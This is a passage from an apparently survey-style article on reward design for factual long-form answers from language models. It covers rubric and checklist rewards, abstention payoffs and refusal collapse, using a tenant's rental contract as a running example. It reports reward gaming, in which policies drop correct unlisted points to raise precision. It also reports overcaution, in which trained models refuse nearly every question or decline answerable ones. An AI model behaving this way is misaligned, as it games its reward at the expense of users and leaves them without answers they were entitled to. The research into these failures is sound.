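Raising β moves the balance further towards coverage, but only up to a point. With β at 1.25, recall reached 35.8 per cent, the same as with the coverage reward, and precision was still 49.0 per cent. With β at 2, precision fell to 43.6 per cent and recall did not improve.

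In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Before training, GPT-4o listed the claims in each conversation, and the researchers measured recall against this list. The reward was ten times the F-score. They also tested a gated version, in which the reward was zero when the F-score was below 0.6.

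| | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| F-score, three passes through the data | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Gated F-score, two passes | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |

Both precision and recall rose, which a truth-only reward rarely achieves. They also rose on a second set of conversations that the model had not trained on. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gate saved one pass through the data, but this is hard to judge because they give no scores for the ungated model after two passes.

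A gate works only if some of the model's answers already pass it. The clinical model started with an average F-score of 0.73. The untrained model in the FORK experiments averaged 0.26, so a gate at 0.6 would have given most of its answers zero. If every answer in a GRPO group scores zero, the model learns nothing from that group.

A weighted sum also lets one side pay for the other, but it can work if the weights are right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, call their method KLCF and use a checklist of facts for each question. Their reward adds three main scores:

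- **Checklist recall** is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly.
- **Checklist precision** is the share stated correctly among those the answer gets either right or wrong. It ignores missing facts.
- **Truth** is the average score that a separate model gives to all the answer's claims for being true.

Every version also included small terms for general quality, length and format. The table shows how different weights affected Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a test of long factual answers. The win rates come from a different test, LongFact.

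| Recall weight | Precision weight | Truth weight | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truth alone reduced recall by more than two fifths, a clear case of narrowing. Rewarding the checklist alone kept recall up but left precision slightly below its starting value. The mixture in the third row raised precision by 12 points without reducing recall.

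In the second-to-last row, the reward used the checklist only to penalise facts that the answer got wrong, and recall still fell to 0.434. A checklist keeps required content in the answer only if the reward falls when an item is missing.

Recall in this table compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, so it measures how much detail an answer gives rather than whether it includes the content it needs. The win rates suggest that the extra detail was useful. The mixed results in *From Refuse to Richness* suggest that weights that suit one model may not suit another.

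### Where the list comes from

Experts are the most obvious source of rubrics. Physicians wrote those for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that criteria for faults to avoid carry 22.5 per cent of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 8.6 per cent in RubricHub. But RubricHub's medical set alone has 12,519 training questions, and asking physicians to write that many rubrics would be expensive.

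Stronger language models can write rubrics in such numbers, but they may list facts that the policy doesn't know. A coverage reward doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so the policy then does best by guessing. The untrained model of Mahmoud and colleagues scored 0.75 on medical questions with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Many criteria state the fact itself, so the prompt contained answers, and the gap doesn't show that the model knew most of the content and left it out.

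When a task comes with a document, the list of required content can come from that document. *ARES* (2026) generates a question, a reference answer and a rubric together from one source text. Harder questions get more criteria, including separate ones for exceptions and common mistakes. Every rubric must have both positive and negative criteria. This approach would suit the rental contract because everything the tenant needs is in it.

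Jhaveri and colleagues also use the source, but they weight every claim in their list equally. After training, the notes still omitted about three in ten claims, and recall alone doesn't distinguish a missing drug allergy from missing small talk. Their precision score gives full credit to anything said in the conversation, so it doesn't penalize filler. However, GPT-5, which took no part in training, found fewer omissions in the trained model's notes and preferred them for completeness and brevity. This is useful support because the reward was based on GPT-4o's judgments.

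The last source is the model's own knowledge. To build a checklist, Li and colleagues sample eight answers to each question from the untrained model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and minor points. The model has therefore already stated every fact on the list at least once, so the reward doesn't push it to guess at facts it never knew.

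However, the list leaves out facts that seldom appear in the model's answers. If a fact appears in 30 per cent of answers, at least one of eight samples will contain it 94 per cent of the time. For a fact that appears in 5 per cent, the figure is only 34 per cent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. Checking against Wikipedia can remove false facts but can't add missing ones.

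They also compared the checklist with a reward that used factual precision and a simple count of claims. When training started from a model already fine-tuned to reason before answering, the count-based reward gave a recall of 0.616 and a precision of 0.568 on LongWiki, while the full KLCF reward gave 0.663 and 0.597. On Factory, a harder test, the F-scores were almost equal, at 0.247 for the count-based reward and 0.242 for KLCF. Naming the facts seems to give a modest advantage here, although recall again measures only detail.

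### When the list is incomplete

Suppose the rubric for the rental contract leaves out the fee for leaving early. Under a coverage reward, mentioning the fee doesn't change the score, and a policy that writes at length will probably mention it anyway. Under a precision score like FORK's, the sentence about the fee earns no credit and counts as unnecessary. A correct summary of all six points has a precision of 5/6 and an F-score of 0.91. Deleting the fee raises the F-score to 1, so the policy learns to leave it out.

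The precision score that prevents padding therefore makes gaps in the list more harmful. This is still specificity gaming, but the reward now directly penalises including a point the list omits. KLCF is more lenient because its truth score accepts true claims that aren't on the checklist, but it accepts the page count for the same reason.

One compromise is to give partial credit. Ryu and colleagues describe a reward for video captions that gives reduced credit to details that are supported but not on the list. If the fee received half credit toward precision, the six-point summary would score 0.96, and deleting the fee would still raise the score, though by less. Leaving unlisted true claims out of the calculation would remove the penalty for the fee, but also for filler. A scorer that has only the list can't distinguish a needed point that somebody forgot to include from a useless one.

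Other methods try to improve the rubric. OnlineRubrics compares the policy's current answers with the original model's at each training step and adds criteria for what the existing rubric misses. It had the highest recall in the FORK comparison, but the model it trained gave answers almost as long as those from plain coverage training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

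*Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so the criteria vary during training. This may stop a policy from adapting too closely to particular criteria, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Combining it with a precision score could backfire, because a needed point would count as filler whenever its criterion was left out.

Developers can look for gaps by scoring answers against a second set of rubrics from a different source. Ryu and colleagues did this with two outside tests. On HealthBench, recall was almost the same for FORK (25.2 per cent) and the coverage reward (25.9). On ResearchQA, a science test with criteria taken from survey articles, FORK reached 58.9 per cent and the coverage reward 64.4, although they had been only one point apart on RubricHub's own science questions. Length alone could explain this difference, since longer answers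 tend to cover more of any list. FORK could also have taught the model to drop useful content that the training rubrics didn't mention.

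## Rewards for handling claims the model is unsure of

Rewards that specifically require the notice period penalize the model for leaving it out, but the model may not know what it is. In the rental contract example, the model's answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A coverage reward encourages it to guess and a truth-only reward encourages it to leave the notice period out, but neither encourages it to tell the tenant that it is unsure.

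### Four responses to a doubtful point

The model can assert the point, state it less precisely, say that it doesn't know, or leave it out without saying so. The table shows the average score for each response under two rewards. The truth-only reward subtracts one point for a wrong claim. The other reward is the earlier rubric for this contract, which gives a quarter of its weight to stating that the notice period is three months.

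| Response | Wording | Truth-only | Rubric | What the tenant learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | "The notice period is three months" | −0.4 | 0.15 | A figure that may be wrong |
| Be less precise | "You must give notice before leaving" | 0 | 0 | That notice is required |
| Declare the gap | "I couldn't establish the notice period" | 0 | 0 | What to look up |
| Drop silently | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

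The last three responses tie under both rewards, so training on either one doesn't favour admitting a gap over hiding it. Plain factual precision can even favour vagueness, because it counts the vague sentence as a supported claim but doesn't count the admission as a claim. The wording of the admission also matters, because "The contract gives no notice period" is itself a claim, and a false one if the contract does give a period.

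The model could also write "probably three months", which gives the tenant a figure and a warning that it may be wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers with such hedges added and the content otherwise unchanged. But many claim checkers ignore hedges, so the reward can penalize a hedged error as much as a confident one.

### Paying a model to decline

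For questions with one answer, developers can break the tie by giving "I don't know" its own payoff. If a right answer earns a, declining earns b and a wrong answer loses c, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds

(b + c)/(a + c)

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The reward also includes a format term and the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. The paper's formula adds this share to the reward for every output, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes it as applying only to wrong answers. Under that description, a wrong answer with half-supported reasoning scores −0.5, and the threshold for answering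 falls to 0.6.

Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 61 | 234 |
| Declining earns 1 | 5 | 122 | 173 |
| Declining loses 1 | 3 | 61 | 236 |

With the standard payoffs, the model gave 61 fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. But it still answered 178 questions and got only five right. That is less than 3 per cent, far below the two-thirds accuracy at which answering is supposed to be worthwhile. The payoffs made the model more cautious but did not teach it to apply the threshold.

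When declining received the same penalty as a wrong answer, guessing could never do worse than declining. Refusals rose early in training, then fell as the model learned to guess. The rewards for answering and declining affected refusals more than the fact-checking term did. The model declined 41 per cent of questions with that term and 37 per cent without it.

### Collapse into refusal

If most answers have less than a two-thirds chance of being right, refusing nearly everything is the best policy under KnowRL's payoffs. Several reproduction runs in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* converged on this policy. Even at the lower learning rate from the KnowRL paper, refusals rose from 7 to 97 per cent when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning stage. Fixing a formatting error that had kept many of the model's claims out of the fact-checking term did not prevent the collapse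 into refusal.

The run that kept refusals low didn't find a good balance either. Its average reward ended at about −0.64, while refusing every question would have earned at least 0. The fine-tuned model rarely refused, so training probably had few refusals to reinforce.

*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and refusals. In such a group, the refusals always score above average. Lowering the reward for refusals may not help, because many versions of GRPO, including the one in KnowRL, divide each score's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If seven answers are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal gets the same boost whether it scored slightly or far above the errors. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, all the scores are equal and learning stops. KARL therefore trains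 in two stages, first letting the model explore what it can answer and then adjusting how often it refuses.

### Choosing the threshold

The confidence a model needs before answering should depend on how harmful an error would be. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong one. It suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50 or 99 per cent confident, respectively. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead sets the reward for stopping according to the value of what happens next, such as passing the question to someone else.

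*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varies the reward for declining. When declining earns 0.5, the confidence threshold for answering is 75 per cent, the same as for a λ of 3. The two reward schemes differ only by a scale factor and a constant offset, and GRPO removes both differences if it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

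If the model says it doesn't know the notice period, the tenant can look it up in a minute, but a wrong notice period could cost the tenant a month's rent. That justifies a high confidence threshold for stating the notice period, and perhaps a lower one for claims where a mistake does little harm.

### Wrong details or correct generalities

A model that can't give a precise answer may still know something useful. Someone who has forgotten which Australian state the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in can say "Australia". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) names this retreat to a less specific answer after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know.

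They tested Pythia, an older family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", and versions with invented names that hardly ever occurred in their training data. The models still usually gave a specific place for the invented names. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to a wrong specific ending and a right general one, such as "a region in his country". The smaller models favoured the general ending, but the larger ones favoured the specific one, more strongly when the prompt gave more background.

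This happened even though the models' internal activity contained the relevant information. Probes on models with more than 2 billion parameters separated real names from invented ones with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other probes predicted whether the next words would be specific or general. The models apparently didn't use the information about whether a name was real to decide how specific to be.

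However, Pythia models are trained only to continue text, and encyclopaedia sentences about births almost always name a place, so "a region in his country" is an unlikely ending whatever the model knows. A model may also recognise a name without knowing the person's birthplace. The study provides little evidence about how a current assistant would summarise a contract, and rewards can make models less specific, as the entailment reward did with news summaries.

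### What fine-tuning teaches a model to do with gaps

Whether a model invents details or leaves them out may depend on a small part of its fine-tuning data, the examples whose facts are new to it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can't easily learn to link these questions to their answers. Instead, it learns the response that works best on average for such examples, and later gives that response to other unfamiliar questions.

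They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways:

- When every example gave the correct answer, the model increasingly gave wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar examples said "I don't know", the model increasingly said so too.
- When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to random examples, how often the model declined did not depend on how familiar the question was.

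Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The model received +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, but declined when doing so scored 0.

For long answers, Kang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question "Who is Bridget Driscoll?" A model trained on a detailed answer full of facts it doesn't know learns to invent details about other people, while a model trained on a one-line answer learns to leave details out. They did not test this pair directly, because it is difficult to write long target answers that keep only what a model knows.

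Their long-answer experiment varied the reward model instead. Both reward models were trained to predict a score of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The first was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which included true facts that Llama hadn't learned, and it overestimated the scores of answers on unfamiliar topics. The second, more conservative model was trained on Llama's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it gave such claims low scores. Policies trained with the conservative model made far fewer false claims than the fine-tuned model they started from, and at least as many true ones.

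The resulting answers can still leave out details without indicating it. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the fine-tuned model named a town, two sisters and the actresses who played them. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. It may have had no other information, but its answer didn't indicate that anything was missing.

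### Building answers from reliable reasoning

Luo and colleagues found a way to produce the long targets that Kang and colleagues considered too difficult to collect. Their method in *Only Say What You Know*, calibration-aware generation, uses fine-tuning instead of a reward:

1. A model writes out its reasoning and then answers a question.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web search results. A step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims have support.
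3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only facts from the reliable steps. It softens or omits the rest and adds nothing new.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so it learns to label its own steps and act on the labels.

The table shows average percentages over five tests.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
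| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 |

Precision rose by 7 to 11 points on every model. Recall fell on the Qwen models and rose on the Llama models, which had also received extra fine-tuning to reason. The smaller models then learned from a larger one trained in the same way, which brought Qwen3-8B's recall back up to 76.8 but lowered its precision by about one point.

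Luo and colleagues call the loss of information minimal, but the Qwen models' answers became 56 to 63 per cent shorter, and the capped recall measure can miss some of the lost detail.

Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the model's answers longer, and the opposite change shortened them. The best threshold for labelling a step reliable was 40 to 50 per cent of its claims being supported. This is lenient, since a step with two supported claims out of five passes at 40 per cent, and GPT-5 is then told to treat the whole step as correct. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, average precision had risen from 68 to 80 per cent.

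GPT-5 has no instruction to mention that something is missing. A model trained on its rewrites therefore learns to be vague about the notice period or to omit it without saying so. An instruction to name important points left unresolved in the reasoning might fix this.

### Rewards for declaring a gap

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for saying what information an unanswerable question is missing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on both answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. On such questions, the model earns 0.3 for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it correctly identified the missing information. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining to answer loses 1.

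| Percentage of questions | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: gap identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Full reward | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No credit for identifying the gap | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for needless refusal | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

The trained model identified the gap in more than half of the unanswerable questions, but the 0.7 credit accounts for only about five percentage points of that share. Fine-tuning on worked examples had already brought the share to 37 per cent before reinforcement learning.

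This reward gives the model credit for declining when the question lacks the information needed to answer it, but not when the model lacks the knowledge. If the contract has no notice clause, the model earns credit for saying so. If the clause exists but the model can't interpret it, guessing earns at least 0 and declining loses 1, so the model should guess. The reward also applies to whole questions, while a summary may have one doubtful point among six. The probe-based training by Prasad and colleagues did reward specific retractions within long answers, but only for claims the model had already made.

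A reward that allows for doubt also needs a limit on hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, limits the number of uncertain phrases in a caption, with a higher limit for longer captions. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.9, so five reduce it to 61 per cent of its original value. The penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified.

### Honest doubt or an excuse for omission

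A shorter answer can reflect a model's knowledge better than a long one. In the KnowRL experiment above, the model refused more often but gave no fewer right answers overall. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model removed false facts without reducing the number of true ones. Readers lose little when a model drops only claims that it would probably have got wrong.

An answer alone doesn't show whether the model was unsure. When Liang and colleagues trained a model without a penalty for needless refusals, it declined 36 per cent of answerable questions, almost twice as many as before training, and answered fewer correctly. It had learned to say "I don't know" even to questions that it could sometimes answer.

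Developers can test whether uncertainty explains an omission by asking the model about each dropped point separately, several times. If the model gives the right notice period nine times out of ten, uncertainty doesn't explain why the summary omitted it, but if it is right only four times out of ten, leaving it out was reasonable. The trained model may also decline to answer these questions, so developers should ask the model it was trained from as well.

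Liu and Wang make such checks easier by training a model to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to every claim. About 60 per cent of the claims given a confidence of 0.6 should be right. Their method uses these confidences to choose which claims to keep, but the same figures could instead mark points for the tenant to check. The tenant needs to know that the contract has a notice period even when the model's doubt is justified.

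### Charging for silence

Developers who have a list of the points an answer needs could score how the model handles each one. Suppose a correct point earns 1, a wrong one loses 3 and an omitted one earns 0. If admitting a gap earns 0.3, the model scores higher by admitting it than by staying silent, but the probability of being right that justifies asserting a point also rises from 0.75 to 0.825. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right about who handles repairs would then say that it doesn't know.

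Subtracting 0.3 for each point the summary silently omits, and nothing for each point it declares uncertain, avoids this side effect. The threshold for asserting a point stays at 0.75, so the best summary states four points and declares that the notice period and the fee are uncertain. Its expected reward is 2.52. Silently omitting those two points lowers the expected reward to 1.92, and the rent-only summary gets −0.58.

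These figures are calculated from the payoffs, not measured in a training run. The reward would also depend on the grader noticing missing points, which language models often fail to do. A summary that declares every point unknown would earn 0, more than a weak model could expect from guessing, so early in training such a model could likewise learn to refuse everything.
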